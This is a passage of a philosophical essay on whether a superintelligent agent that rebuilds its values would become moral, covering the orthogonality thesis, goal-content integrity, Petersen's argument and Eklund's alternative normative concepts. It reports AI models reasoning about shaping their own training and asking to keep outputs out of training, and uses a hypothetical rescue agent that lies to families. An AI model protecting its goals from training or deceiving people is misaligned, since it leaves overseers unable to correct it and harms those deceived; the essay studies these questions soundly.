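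Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). An artificial agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

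The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says the thesis is false if we take it literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that the agent would need, say, twenty years each time it checked what it wanted.

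Armstrong defends the restricted thesis by pointing out that its opponents must claim there is some goal no highly intelligent agent could have. If they were right, a society that spent a million years and vast resources trying to build an intelligent machine with that goal would fail, which is hard to believe if the goal is, for example, counting sand.

But critics can grant that superhuman agents that care nothing for promises are possible and still argue that they could be rare. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the view that nearly all pairings of intelligence and goals are possible from the view that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. It also criticizes Armstrong for arguing only against the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by humans would share a small set of goals.

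The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate, but Bostrom argues that it does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent's desires might be stronger, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even work so differently from us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Bostrom also argues that the thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because an agent could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts.

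The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both realism and internalism. It conflicts with Häggström's conditions only if "sufficiently intelligent" means intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Someone who counts moral understanding as part of intelligence can accept that a brilliant planner might not care about morality, but deny that such a planner is fully intelligent. Bostrom uses his narrow sense because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a brilliant planner could have enormous effects whether or not we call it fully intelligent.

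### Why an agent would protect its goals

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and it leaves open whether an agent would change its goal after learning more. Bostrom argues separately that agents usually have a reason not to. An agent that keeps its present final goal will continue working towards it and is therefore likely to achieve more of it, so it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity".

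Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent has only one final goal, G, which is to finish rescues on schedule. It has learned the moral truth and is considering whether to replace G with a moral goal, M. It predicts these results:

| Choice | Units of G | Units of M |
|---|---|---|
| Keep G | 100 | 10 |
| Adopt M | 10 | 100 |

Adopting M would be ten times better by M's standard. But the agent still has G when it makes the choice, so it compares 100 units of G with 10 and keeps G. It can do this without doubting the moral truth. It may even correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but that gives it no reason to change now, because being glad is not its goal and finishing rescues on schedule is.

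The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent agent that makes paperclips could not see that preserving ecosystems is better by some more fundamental measure, and switch. Häggström answered that an agent that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, and that assumption would be false if his three conditions held.

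Sometimes an agent can serve its old goal best by giving it up. Häggström imagines a more powerful agent that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the other agent will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Switching goals would result in more paperclips, so the paperclip maker switches, unless it follows a decision theory designed to resist blackmail.

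Bostrom gives a friendlier example, in which an agent that others cannot trust misses out on useful deals. It might therefore make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. A superhuman agent could come to care about promises this way, but it would have no need to extend the new goal to a widow with nothing to offer it.

An agent may also delete part of its goals because storing that part uses resources that would probably be more useful elsewhere. If the agent at the mine had a rule about the belongings of the dead that it almost never used, it could lose the rule this way.

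In all these cases the agent changes its goal because of threats, deals or costs, and moral truth plays no part. Moral discoveries could make more difference to an agent that doesn't have a single clear goal. For example, an agent might want to do whatever is most worth doing and be unsure whether that is G or M. Let p be the probability it gives to M, and assume that it can compare units of the two. Keeping G is then worth 100(1 − p) + 10p, and adopting M is worth 10(1 − p) + 100p. If p is 0.6, keeping G is worth 46 and adopting M is worth 64. The agent should adopt M whenever p is above 0.5, and learning moral truths could raise p. But moral truths affect its choice only because it already wanted to do what is worth doing. An agent that simply wants G can become certain that M is right and still have no motive to adopt it.

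An agent's goals may also conflict. If it wants both to keep to the schedule and to keep families calm, without a fixed way of weighing the two, it has no single measure by which to defend its present goals. Bostrom notes that people sometimes change their final goals to make them more consistent. People can also have goals about their own goals. Someone who wants to become more compassionate has a reason to change their goals, and someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake.

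Finally, a goal may be too vague for the calculation. If G leaves unclear whether a rescue is finished when the miners are out or when the crew has sealed the shaft, the agent must decide what G means before it can work out how many units of G each choice would yield.

An agent that revises its values from scratch probably began with goals that were uncertain, conflicting or vague, since otherwise it would have had a strong reason to keep them. But it might end up with a single clear goal, such as finishing on schedule. It would then have a reason to keep that goal, even if it learned moral truths that would have changed its mind earlier. A moral discovery is therefore more likely to influence the agent during the revision than afterwards.

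Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If Häggström's three conditions hold, it always ends at the true morality. The path could also end at one of a moderate number of points, depending on the agent's starting goals.

### Could the agent question its own goal?

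Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that an agent able to reason about everything could also reason about whether its goal is worth having. They think the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity is invalid because its premises use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would surpass humans in virtually every field and escape our control is about general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis, which the argument also relies on, is only about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach given goals. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons, so Müller and Cannon expect a generally superintelligent agent to be able to as well.

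Müller and Cannon ask why a vastly improved version of AlphaGo would reach some insights but not others. People who fear such a system expect it to realise that it cannot win at Go if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

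They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. This comparison helps their argument less than it seems to, because the general changes only her means and keeps her goal of winning the war, which a purely instrumental intelligence could also do.

Häggström agrees that the Go system could consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but thinks it might correctly decide that keeping them isn't better. Greater intelligence should make an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the system uses "better" to mean "leading to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better, all else being equal, is false.

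This reply is weak because the system could learn what we mean by "better", just as an American can learn that "pants" means underwear in Britain. It could then know that keeping promises is better in our sense. Häggström makes a stronger point when he asks what the system would do with such knowledge. If it learned that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, it could agree and reply that it cares only about Go.

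Dung replies to Müller and Cannon that being able to reconsider a goal does not give an agent a motive to change it. In Dung's example, a football player wants their team to win. The player could think about this goal as carefully as they liked, but changing it might lead them to join the other team, which would make their present team less likely to win.

People sometimes change what they want most, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence would not. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is unconvincing because a hunger striker still feels the drive to eat but seems to care about a political cause for its own sake, and people take up and abandon such causes.

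Dung also suggests that in AI systems, unlike in humans, something other than reasoning may determine the final goals. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise a reward they specify, and training on almost any reward can produce great skill. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. But these systems cannot reflect on their goals, so they tell us little about agents that can. Dung leaves open whether a simple reward could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence, and whether his point holds for other kinds of training.

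Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, raises a more serious challenge. He suggests, partly because of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning about the rest of the world may depend on each other. If so, designers might find it hard to build a superintelligence indifferent to morality. Dung answers that skill at moral reasoning does not make an agent want to be moral. But Railton describes responding appropriately to what matters morally, which might include caring about it. To find out whether he is right, we would have to study how these capacities develop.

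The history of science does not settle whether intelligence leads to moral insight. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, because many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and had good reason to leave in any case. Armstrong lists highly intelligent people who did evil or supported it, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, who was a Nazi, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with letter bombs. His examples show that highly intelligent humans can be evil, but not how often they are.

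Müller and Cannon seem to be right that a superhuman agent could ask whether its goal was worth having. Dung also seems to be right that if the agent had a single clear goal, the answer would not change what it did. Whether the answer would change a superhuman agent's behavior therefore depends largely on whether the agent would have such a goal.

### Petersen's argument that a superintelligence would be ethical

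Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks that most of them would not. Even an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't say whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could ever use because the agent has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. He argues that an agent which had to work out what such a goal meant would probably become ethical in the process:

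1. Designers cannot fully specify a complicated final goal in advance.
2. The agent must therefore learn what its goal is.
3. The best way to learn it is to look for coherence between the possible versions of the goal and the agent's beliefs about the world.
4. Coherence requires the agent's goals to fit with those of its future selves.
5. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between an agent's future selves and its successors. Its goals must fit with theirs too.
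6. They must also fit with the goals of its predecessors, including the humans who designed it.
7. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people, so the agent will look for a coherent combination of everyone's goals, and this is what ethical reasoning consists in.

Designers plausibly cannot fully specify a complicated goal, but some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, need little explanation. Petersen concedes that engineers might even define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size. He suspects that a goal like this could not drive a genuine superintelligence, but admits that if it could, we would be "in serious trouble".

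A vague goal does not force the agent to learn anything. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, could choose the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy and make them 20 nanometres long. It will look for the right interpretation only if it already cares about getting the goal right.

Petersen recognises that learning a final goal faces something like the regress argument, since any standard the agent used to correct its goal would seem to have been its real goal all along. He answers that coherence can serve as a standard without being a goal itself. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warmth and good company above money, we can say either that he has a new final goal or that he better understands the happiness he always wanted. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two.

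This is a good account of how people change, and coherence could also guide an agent that had given up its inherited morality. But many sets of values are coherent. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula, so he does not claim that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. He relies on what the agent will believe about itself and its relation to others.

Petersen's argument that an agent's goals must fit those of its future selves starts from Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pains except those on future Tuesdays. Street imagines a similar woman, Hortense, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense is so incoherent that she hardly counts as one person. This supports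 the idea that an agent with long plans needs stable goals, but those goals don't have to be good. An agent that always wants to finish rescues on schedule would never have to force its future self to follow its plans.

It is also plausible that software would not sharply distinguish its future selves from its successors. Bostrom similarly suggests that we might sometimes identify software agents by their goals rather than their bodies or memories. But an agent that wants its successors to pursue G need not care about the successors themselves, and it would have a reason to delete any that stopped pursuing G.

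The weakest step is the one from successors to predecessors, which Petersen says is his own addition. An agent can bring about more of G by making sure its successors pursue G, but not by respecting what its predecessors wanted. The designers of the agent at the mine presumably cared about the schedule because they wanted trapped miners to survive. The agent could know this and still care only about the schedule. Similarly, many people know that sexual desire evolved because it led their ancestors to reproduce, and they use contraception without incoherence.

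Petersen could reply that while the agent's goal is still vague, its designers' intentions are the best evidence of what it is. This would be true if the goal were to do what the designers meant, and designers might try to build such an agent. But an agent that revises its values from scratch no longer defers to its designers.

The last step does not follow, because two things can differ without a sharp line between them. There is no sharp line between day and night, but we can tell noon from midnight. The agent could still give its designers' goals a great deal of weight and a stranger's almost none. Even an agent that counted everyone's goals equally might not be reasoning ethically, since it would count a sadist's wish to watch people suffer, and it could make conflicting goals cohere by ignoring whichever were hardest to fit in.

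Petersen estimates that there is about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. If the argument's seven steps were independent and equally probable, each would need a probability of about 84 per cent to give this result. Lowering only the probability of the step about predecessors, to 30 per cent, would reduce the total to about 11 per cent. These figures only illustrate how much the conclusion depends on one doubtful step. A superintelligence might also become ethical in some other way.

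### Goal protection in existing AI models

Researchers have seen some AI models reason about how training might change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without prompting, how its actions could shape future models. It appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, and the researchers' best guess is that this reasoning grew out of attempts to obtain reward during training. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes similar reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. It also asked for some of its outputs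 to be left out of training. These observations suggest that a model can reason about protecting its goals from training, but we can learn very little from them about revision from scratch, because neither model was trying to replace its own values.

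## Would the new concepts still be moral concepts?

An agent that has rebuilt its values may go on using the word "right". The agent at the mine might say that it was right to tell the families, falsely, that the drilling crew could hear knocking, and we would say that it was wrong. This may not be a moral disagreement, even though it looks like one. If the agent now calls an act "right" when it gets the work finished soonest, its claim may be true, and we could accept it without changing our minds about anything.

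### Moral Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and lakes contain a compound called XYZ instead of H2O, which the people there call "water". Putnam thought their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, because those are the liquids the two communities have been drinking and talking about. If a chemist on Earth says "water is H2O" and a chemist on Twin Earth says "water is XYZ", both are correct and they do not disagree.

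Richard Boyd, a naturalist realist, proposed that moral words refer in a similar way. His theory, as McPherson (2018) explains in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, is that a word refers to whatever causally regulates a community's use of it. Suppose people have tended over the centuries to call acts "right" because those acts met human needs. Then "right" refers to meeting human needs, even if nobody has defined it that way.

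Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in the early 1990s with a thought experiment about a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to praise and blame one another. But different features of acts regulate their use of the words. Suppose consequences regulate our use, and rules such as "do not lie" regulate theirs. Horgan and Timmons attribute the difference to temperament, since people on Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than we do.

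Suppose a doctor from each planet considers whether to lie to a dying patient to spare him distress. Ours says it would be right, and theirs says it would be wrong. On the causal theory, the two doctors are talking about different properties, so both can be correct, like the two chemists. But it seems clear that the doctors disagree. Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words do not refer in the way "water" does.

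The doctors seem to disagree, but people can be at odds without contradicting each other. If two friends have one evening together, and one wants to see an opera and the other a football match, neither need have said anything false. A causal theorist can say that the doctors are at odds in this way, because they cannot both get what they want for the patient. But to defend the theory like this, the theorist has to give up the idea that both doctors are trying to answer the same question and at least one of them is wrong. Many people become realists because they want to keep that idea.

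### Same role, different extension

Matti Eklund, a philosopher at Uppsala University, drew a more general problem from cases like this in his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is what it is true of, from its normative role, which is what people do with it when they think and talk about how to act. For example, when we judge that we ought to do something, we are usually motivated to do it, we tend to approve of others who do it, and we blame people who don't.

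In a scenario Eklund calls Alternative, which Lau (2022) quotes in *How to choose normative concepts*, a community speaks a language almost the same as English. Their words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same normative roles as ours, but different extensions. These people may be perfectly correct about what is "right" in their sense and devoted to doing it, but they are still not trying to do what is right in our sense.

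The agent at the mine could be a community of one, with its own concept, "kwight". An act is kwight if, of all the acts available, it gets the work finished soonest. The agent does whatever it judges kwight, criticises other machines for acts that are not kwight, and regrets its own. It also has a concept "kwought", which it uses where we would use "ought". It can be true both that we ought not to deceive the families and that the agent kwought to deceive them.

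It might be hard to notice that an agent had changed concepts in this way. Finishing a rescue soonest usually saves the most lives, so right and kwight acts would often coincide. Suppose they coincide in 95 per cent of the agent's decisions. If inspectors checked 20 decisions at random, the chance of finding no difference would be 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent.

Realists need not be troubled by any of this. What Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, calls mere realism requires only that some normative claims are objectively true, and there could be objective facts about both what is right and what is kwight. His target is the ardent realist, who thinks that "reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting". McPherson illustrates the difference with an oracle that tells you that there are mind-independent normative facts, that you have excellent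 access to them, and that nearly all your normative beliefs are true. This seems to be everything a realist could want, but the agent could get the same assurances about kwightness from the same oracle.

Ardent realists want to say that the agent is still using the wrong concept. Suppose we tell it that it ought to use "right". This is true, but the agent also kwought to use "kwight", since deliberating about what is right would slow it down. If we say there are better reasons to be guided by rightness, the agent can use its own counterpart of "reason" to say the same about kwightness. McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

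The symmetry does not hold for every pair of concepts, because a concept can count against its own use. If the agent wasted hours each day calculating which act was kwight, using the concept would not be kwight, so the agent would have reason, in its own terms, to drop it. The same could happen with "right" if people who thought about rightness behaved worse than people who did not. But many concepts would not count against their own use, just as many rival standards for choosing values meet their own criteria.

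Drake (2020), in *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"*, traces the difficulty to what Eklund calls the Further Question, which asks whose normative concepts we should use. The word "should" must itself express someone's normative concept. If the concept is ours, the answer is likely to favour our concepts, and if we translate the question into the agent's terms, the answer is likely to favour the agent's. It is hard to word the question that the ardent realist wants to ask.

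It does not help to introduce a new word and say that "right" is privileged and "kwight" is not. Eklund replies that "privileged" may be either normative or descriptive. If it is normative, meaning something like "such that we ought to use it", the agent has a counterpart of it that applies to "kwight". If it is descriptive, like "simple" or "used by most people", both sides can agree about which concept is privileged, but they are no longer discussing which one to live by. Lau compares this to two groups who must take the objects with some unknown normative property out of a bag of cubes and spheres. If one group announces that the property is being a cube, it has to explain why shape is relevant.

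A realist could say that there is an answer but nobody can express it. Eklund considers this desperate, because what nobody can say, presumably nobody can think either. He suspects that there is no Further Question.

### Which standard to use

Some philosophers conclude that the question of which normative concepts to use has no correct answer, and that many questions about how to treat machines therefore have none either. Suppose humans decide whose interests count by asking who has moral status, which only carbon-based beings have. A society of machines instead asks who has "shmoral status", which only silicon-based beings have. Each society protects the beings with its own status and blames anyone who ignores their interests.

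A flood now threatens a building with ten people on one floor and a hundred of the machines on another, and a rescuer can reach only one floor in time. She knows that the people have moral status and lack shmoral status, and that the reverse is true of the machines. She also knows what each of them would feel and lose. To choose a floor, she still has to decide which standard to use. Learning more about moral status will not help, because she already knows who has it. She might say that beings with moral status are the ones who matter. But if "matter" only means "have moral status", the machines can reply that silicon-based beings are the ones who "shmatter".

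Most of us would object that the example is rigged, because if the machines can suffer, it would be wrong to leave them to drown just because they contain silicon. This seems correct, but it relies on the concept "wrong", and the argument applies to that concept as well. Leaving the machines may be both wrong and kwight, so the rescuer still has to choose between two concepts, though these are more general than the first pair.

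An ardent realist might appeal to the metaphysical idea that some concepts, such as "electron", group things that really belong together, unlike "electron or teapot". Philosophers, following Plato, say that such concepts carve nature at its joints. If reality also has normative joints, "right" might follow one of them, while the agent's concept, "kwight", cuts across it and groups things that don't belong together, as "electron or teapot" does.

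The philosophers who think that there is no correct answer can grant all this and still ask why anyone is bound to follow the joints. A physicist who ignores the joints of nature will make worse predictions, which she presumably doesn't want. The agent's predictions would be no worse if it used "kwight", and it could know exactly where the normative joints were. If we called this a mistake, we would have to say that the agent ought to follow the joints, and it could agree but add that it kwought not. Lau makes the same point by imagining that a capricious god has made it impossible for us to use any normative concepts but our own. Our concepts would certainly be special, but the god's preference would not give them the kind of authority that ardent realists have in mind. It is not obvious why metaphysical privilege would give them that authority either.

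One worry about the argument is that it seems to apply to belief too. Call a belief "shmustified" if you would reach it by expecting the future to be unlike the past. Someone who bets on shmustified beliefs will lose a lot of money, even though it is shmustified to believe that the bets will pay off. If nobody is bound by normative joints, nobody seems to be bound by the usual standards of evidence either. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Anyone who cannot accept it has reason to suspect that the argument about "right" contains a mistake, even if they cannot find it.

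The argument also depends on the assumption that a normative joint is a feature of the world like any other, such as a coastline, and that the agent can notice it and ignore it. An ardent realist need not accept this assumption.

### Does a concept's role determine what it is true of?

Eklund thinks that ardent realists should try to show that concepts like "kwight" are impossible. They could model their argument on the word "and". We may infer "P and Q" from P and Q taken together, and we may infer either one from "P and Q". Many philosophers think these rules settle what "and" means, so any word that obeyed them would mean the same thing. If "ought" were like this, every being that used a concept to settle deliberation, motivate action and support criticism would be talking about the same thing. The agent's "kwight" would then be true of exactly the acts that are right, whatever the agent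 thought. The agent would be mistaken about the false news, and our disagreement with it would be genuine.

T. M. Scanlon has defended his realism by denying that such alternatives are possible, though Eklund notes that Scanlon does not explain why they are impossible. An explanation would be hard to give. The rules for "and" determine which sentences have to be true together, and rules of that kind could determine a word's meaning. It is much less clear how a concept's power to motivate people could determine which acts it is true of. The most prominent theories of reference bring in other factors, such as the causes of a word's use or the beliefs people associate with it. Lau reports an argument by Laura and François Schroeter that no plausible account of a normative concept's role would fix what it refers to.

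Even if role did fix extension, there could be concepts with slightly different roles. An agent might use a concept to settle what to do and to criticise its own plans, but never to blame anyone. This concept would not be a counterpart of our "ought", so it could have a different extension, yet the agent could still use it instead of "ought" to decide what to do. Eklund calls this problem the embarrassment of riches. He suggests that an ardent realist could answer it by supposing that normative properties are sparse, so that only one of the competing roles has a matching normative property. Drake objects that this is a speculative metaphysical assumption that many people will not find natural. Even if it is true, the role with the matching property might be the agent's and not ours.

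McPherson doubts that this strategy has much to do with ardent realism. A word could obey the rules for "and" until a certain date and the rules for "or" from then on. These rules would determine its meaning just as well as the ordinary ones do, so it would have no alternative in Eklund's sense. Yet nobody would say that reality favours using it. Similarly, showing that nothing else could play the role of "ought" would not show that reality favours acting on it.

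In *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts*, a master's thesis at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Spiller (2026) argues that Eklund relies on an unstated assumption about how normative concepts differ from one another, which Spiller calls the Fragility Assumption. The assumption is false on some current views of normative concepts, and if those views are right, the supposed alternatives are not alternatives. Spiller concludes that Eklund has to argue for the assumption before his challenge is a serious problem for realists.

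This is a fair demand, since Eklund's scenario works only if a difference in extension makes "right" and "kwight" two concepts. If one concept could survive such differences, we might say that the agent has our concept of rightness and applies it badly. But we would then have to explain what makes the concept true of our acts and not of the agent's. The agent could also avoid the issue by stipulating that "kwight" is true only of whatever finishes the work soonest, then continuing to be guided by it. We could refuse to call this a normative concept, but the agent would still have to be guided by something.

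### Properties with authority

McPherson's defence of ardent realism allows that concepts like "kwight" may be possible. He first distinguishes norms that have real authority over what to do from norms that merely set a standard. In crazyhouse, a variant of chess, players may put captured pieces back on the board, which is illegal in ordinary chess. This difference is not troubling, because the rules of a game are not meant to settle how to live. A player may also have a move that she ought to make according to chess but ought not to make according to etiquette, because it would humiliate her opponent. But McPherson thinks it makes no sense to suppose that two standards both have final authority and require her to do opposite things.

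He can then state without metaphor what ardent realists believe. They think that certain ways of acting have properties with this kind of authority, that no competing ways have them, and that the favoured ways have no authoritative properties that count against them.

Eklund replies that the agent can claim its own kind of authority for kwightness. McPherson answers that this misunderstands the term "authority", which was introduced to mean being objectively special in the relevant way. If a being who knew everything and understood every concept saw no difference in importance between rightness and kwightness, neither property would have authority. Insisting that the two are symmetrical therefore amounts to denying that anything has authority, and realists already knew that some people deny this. McPherson would give a similar answer to anyone who asks why we are beholden to normative joints.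 If a joint is a property with authority, there is no further question about why it matters, because mattering consists in having such a property.

McPherson's answer shows that ardent realists can say what they believe, but not that "right" picks out the property with authority. Our concept might fail to pick out that property while the agent's does, or both might fail. In a review of Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson describes this as a new kind of sceptical worry, since all our normative beliefs could be true and we could still be getting something important wrong.

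There may also be more than one kind of authority. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) identify evidence for the view that several notions of authoritative normativity are equally good candidates and pick out conflicting norms. If so, the symmetry returns. They discuss resisting this conclusion by arguing either that one candidate is better than the rest or that the candidates do not deeply conflict.

### Would the answer settle what to do?

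Suppose an ardent realist proves that "right" is privileged and "kwight" is not. Lau argues that the practical question of which concept to adopt would remain, and that the realist faces a dilemma in answering it.

On a view of practical reasoning that goes back to Aquinas, facts settle what to do only by showing how to achieve an end that someone already has. Ice cream in the fridge settles what to do for a person who wants ice cream. Likewise, the fact that "right" is privileged would settle which concept to use only for an agent that wanted to use privileged concepts. The agent at the mine wants to finish on schedule, so it could accept the proof and go on using "kwight". The choice of concepts would then depend on what agents want, which is what ardent realists hoped to avoid.

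The realist could instead say that action itself has an aim, regardless of what the agent wants, and that using privileged concepts helps achieve that aim. Lau lists six incompatible accounts of this aim, including self-understanding, making oneself into an agent, and facing challenges. Even if philosophers agreed that the aim is self-understanding, it is hard to see why using a privileged concept would help an agent understand itself better.

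Lau's dilemma is less damaging if ardent realism is only a claim about which concept is correct. A realist can then say that the agent is making a mistake even though no fact would persuade it to stop. Lau partly accepts this. He thinks it reasonable to believe that our concepts are privileged without being able to prove it from neutral ground, as long as they work well and have a respectable origin. But we would use our own concepts to decide which origins are respectable, and the agent could likewise use its concepts to approve of their origins.

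### Whether expressivism does better

Expressivists can easily explain why the two doctors disagree. One expresses approval of the lie and the other disapproval, so they are at odds whatever causes them to use their words. Likewise, if the agent's word "kwight" expresses approval, as "right" does, we can translate it as "right" and reject what the agent says about the false news.

Eklund argues that this does not give ardent realists what they want. Suppose, as many expressivists believe, that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it. Then anyone who approves of an act can call it both right and kwight, and will conclude that the two concepts have the same extension. But the agent can reason the same way from its approval of different acts. Their conclusions show only that each speaker uses both words to express approval.

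Camil Golub argues that expressivists can do more. He thinks that if "right" and "kwight" really compete, ordinary moral argument can settle what both are true of, and we can argue that our claims are true and the agent's are false. Eklund asks what would make our claims true and the agent's false. If the answer is that the world is that way, or that the role of "ought" fixes what it is true of, realists could say the same, and expressivism has added nothing. If the answer is that truth depends on who is inquiring, reality does not favour either side.

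Eklund also sketches a different use for expressivism, which Justin Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg favour, though Eklund leaves open whether it is plausible. After the rescuer in the flood knows what is right and what is kwight, she still seems to have a question. It may be a question about what to do rather than about any fact, and she would answer it by deciding. This would explain why no discovery seems to answer the question and why it does not feel empty. This account would not help an ardent realist, because a decision to go by "kwight" would not be false.

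### How far the content can drift

So far, nothing has limited what an alternative concept could apply to. Philippa Foot argued in "Moral Beliefs", a paper from the late 1950s, that there are limits. Her opponents, including R. M. Hare, thought that a judgement's form makes it moral. On their view, if someone sincerely prescribes an act for everyone and lets this prescription override their other aims, they are making a moral judgement, whatever the act is.

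Foot replied that we could not understand someone who said that clasping one's hands three times in an hour was a good action, unless they supplied some special background. She compared this with pride. A man can be proud only of something he sees as in some way his own and as some sort of achievement or advantage. If he says he is proud of the sky, we look for a strange belief that would explain it, and if there is none, we doubt that he feels pride. Foot thought that moral virtues must similarly have some connection with human good and harm.

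Suppose the agent revises its values again and now cares most about sorting gravel by colour. It drops every other project to do this and criticises anyone who mixes grey stones with brown ones. Its concept has the normative role that Eklund describes, but on Foot's view it is not a moral concept unless the agent has some further belief, such as that mixed gravel makes the tunnels collapse.

Foot's point and Eklund's are compatible, because a concept can be normative without being moral. The agent uses the gravel concept to decide what to do, so the concept is a rival to "right" in that role. The agent has changed the subject only in the sense that it is no longer asking a moral question.

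"Kwight" is a harder case. While there were miners to save, a rule about finishing soonest was obviously connected with good and harm, because people would die if the work took longer. But the agent kept the rule after it learned that nobody had survived. If it can still explain why speed matters to anyone, perhaps because another mine needs the drill, we can understand it as holding a harsh moral view. If it can't, the schedule has become like the gravel.

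Foot wrote about human good, and a superhuman agent might care about beings that she did not consider. An agent that gave great weight to the suffering of insects or the plans of other machines would use "right" in ways that surprised us, but we would easily recognize that it was talking about morality. A better test therefore seems to be whether a concept is connected with how well or badly any being fares. This test has no sharp boundary. Some human moral codes contain rules about food or dress that seem to have little to do with harm, but people who follow these rules usually connect them with purity, respect or the will of a god, which may be enough to make the rules moral.

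Passing the test does not give a concept authority over the agent. For example, the agent can agree that sorting gravel is not a moral aim and still keep sorting it.

### When the agent has changed the subject

An agent can also keep applying "right" to the things it is true of but stop using it to guide decisions or criticism. McPherson discusses Eklund's example of a community that introduces the word "thgir" and stipulates that it is true of whatever our "right" is true of, but never uses it to decide what to do or to criticise anyone. The agent at the mine might keep "right" only as a label for predicting when humans will object. It could then apply the word more accurately than we do and agree that the false news was wrong, without treating that as a reason against what it did.

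Role and extension can each change by degrees, but the clear cases fall into four groups:

| | Extension kept | Extension lost |
|---|---|---|
| Role kept | The agent has our concept. It may disagree with us about particular acts, and then at least one side is mistaken. | The agent opposes us about what to do. On a causal theory, it has changed the subject and may not contradict us. On an expressivist view, it disagrees with us. If the new concept has no connection with how any being fares, it is no longer a moral concept. |
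| Role lost | The agent has changed the subject. It can sort acts into right and wrong as we do, but uses the result only as information. | The agent has changed the subject completely. If it still says "right", it shares only the word with us. |

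## Can human concepts describe an agent that rewrites itself?

An agent that no longer thinks in moral terms can still be cruel, but "cruel" describes a mind as well as an act. When we say the agent at the mine told the families a cruel lie, we imply that it knew the miners were dead, intended the families to believe otherwise, and gave no weight to what they would suffer. If it could rewrite itself so freely that words like "knew" and "intended" no longer applied to it, we could not call it cruel, even if we were certain that cruelty is wrong.

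### How we find a mind

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a speaker whose language we don't know. We can't tell what her sentences mean without knowing a good deal about what she believes, and we can't learn her beliefs in any detail until we understand her sentences.

Davidson's solution is to begin by assuming that she is mostly right. If she accepts a sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, we translate it as "it is raining". We do something similar with people who speak our own language. Davidson imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different place.) If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch, though he may have misidentified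 the boat.

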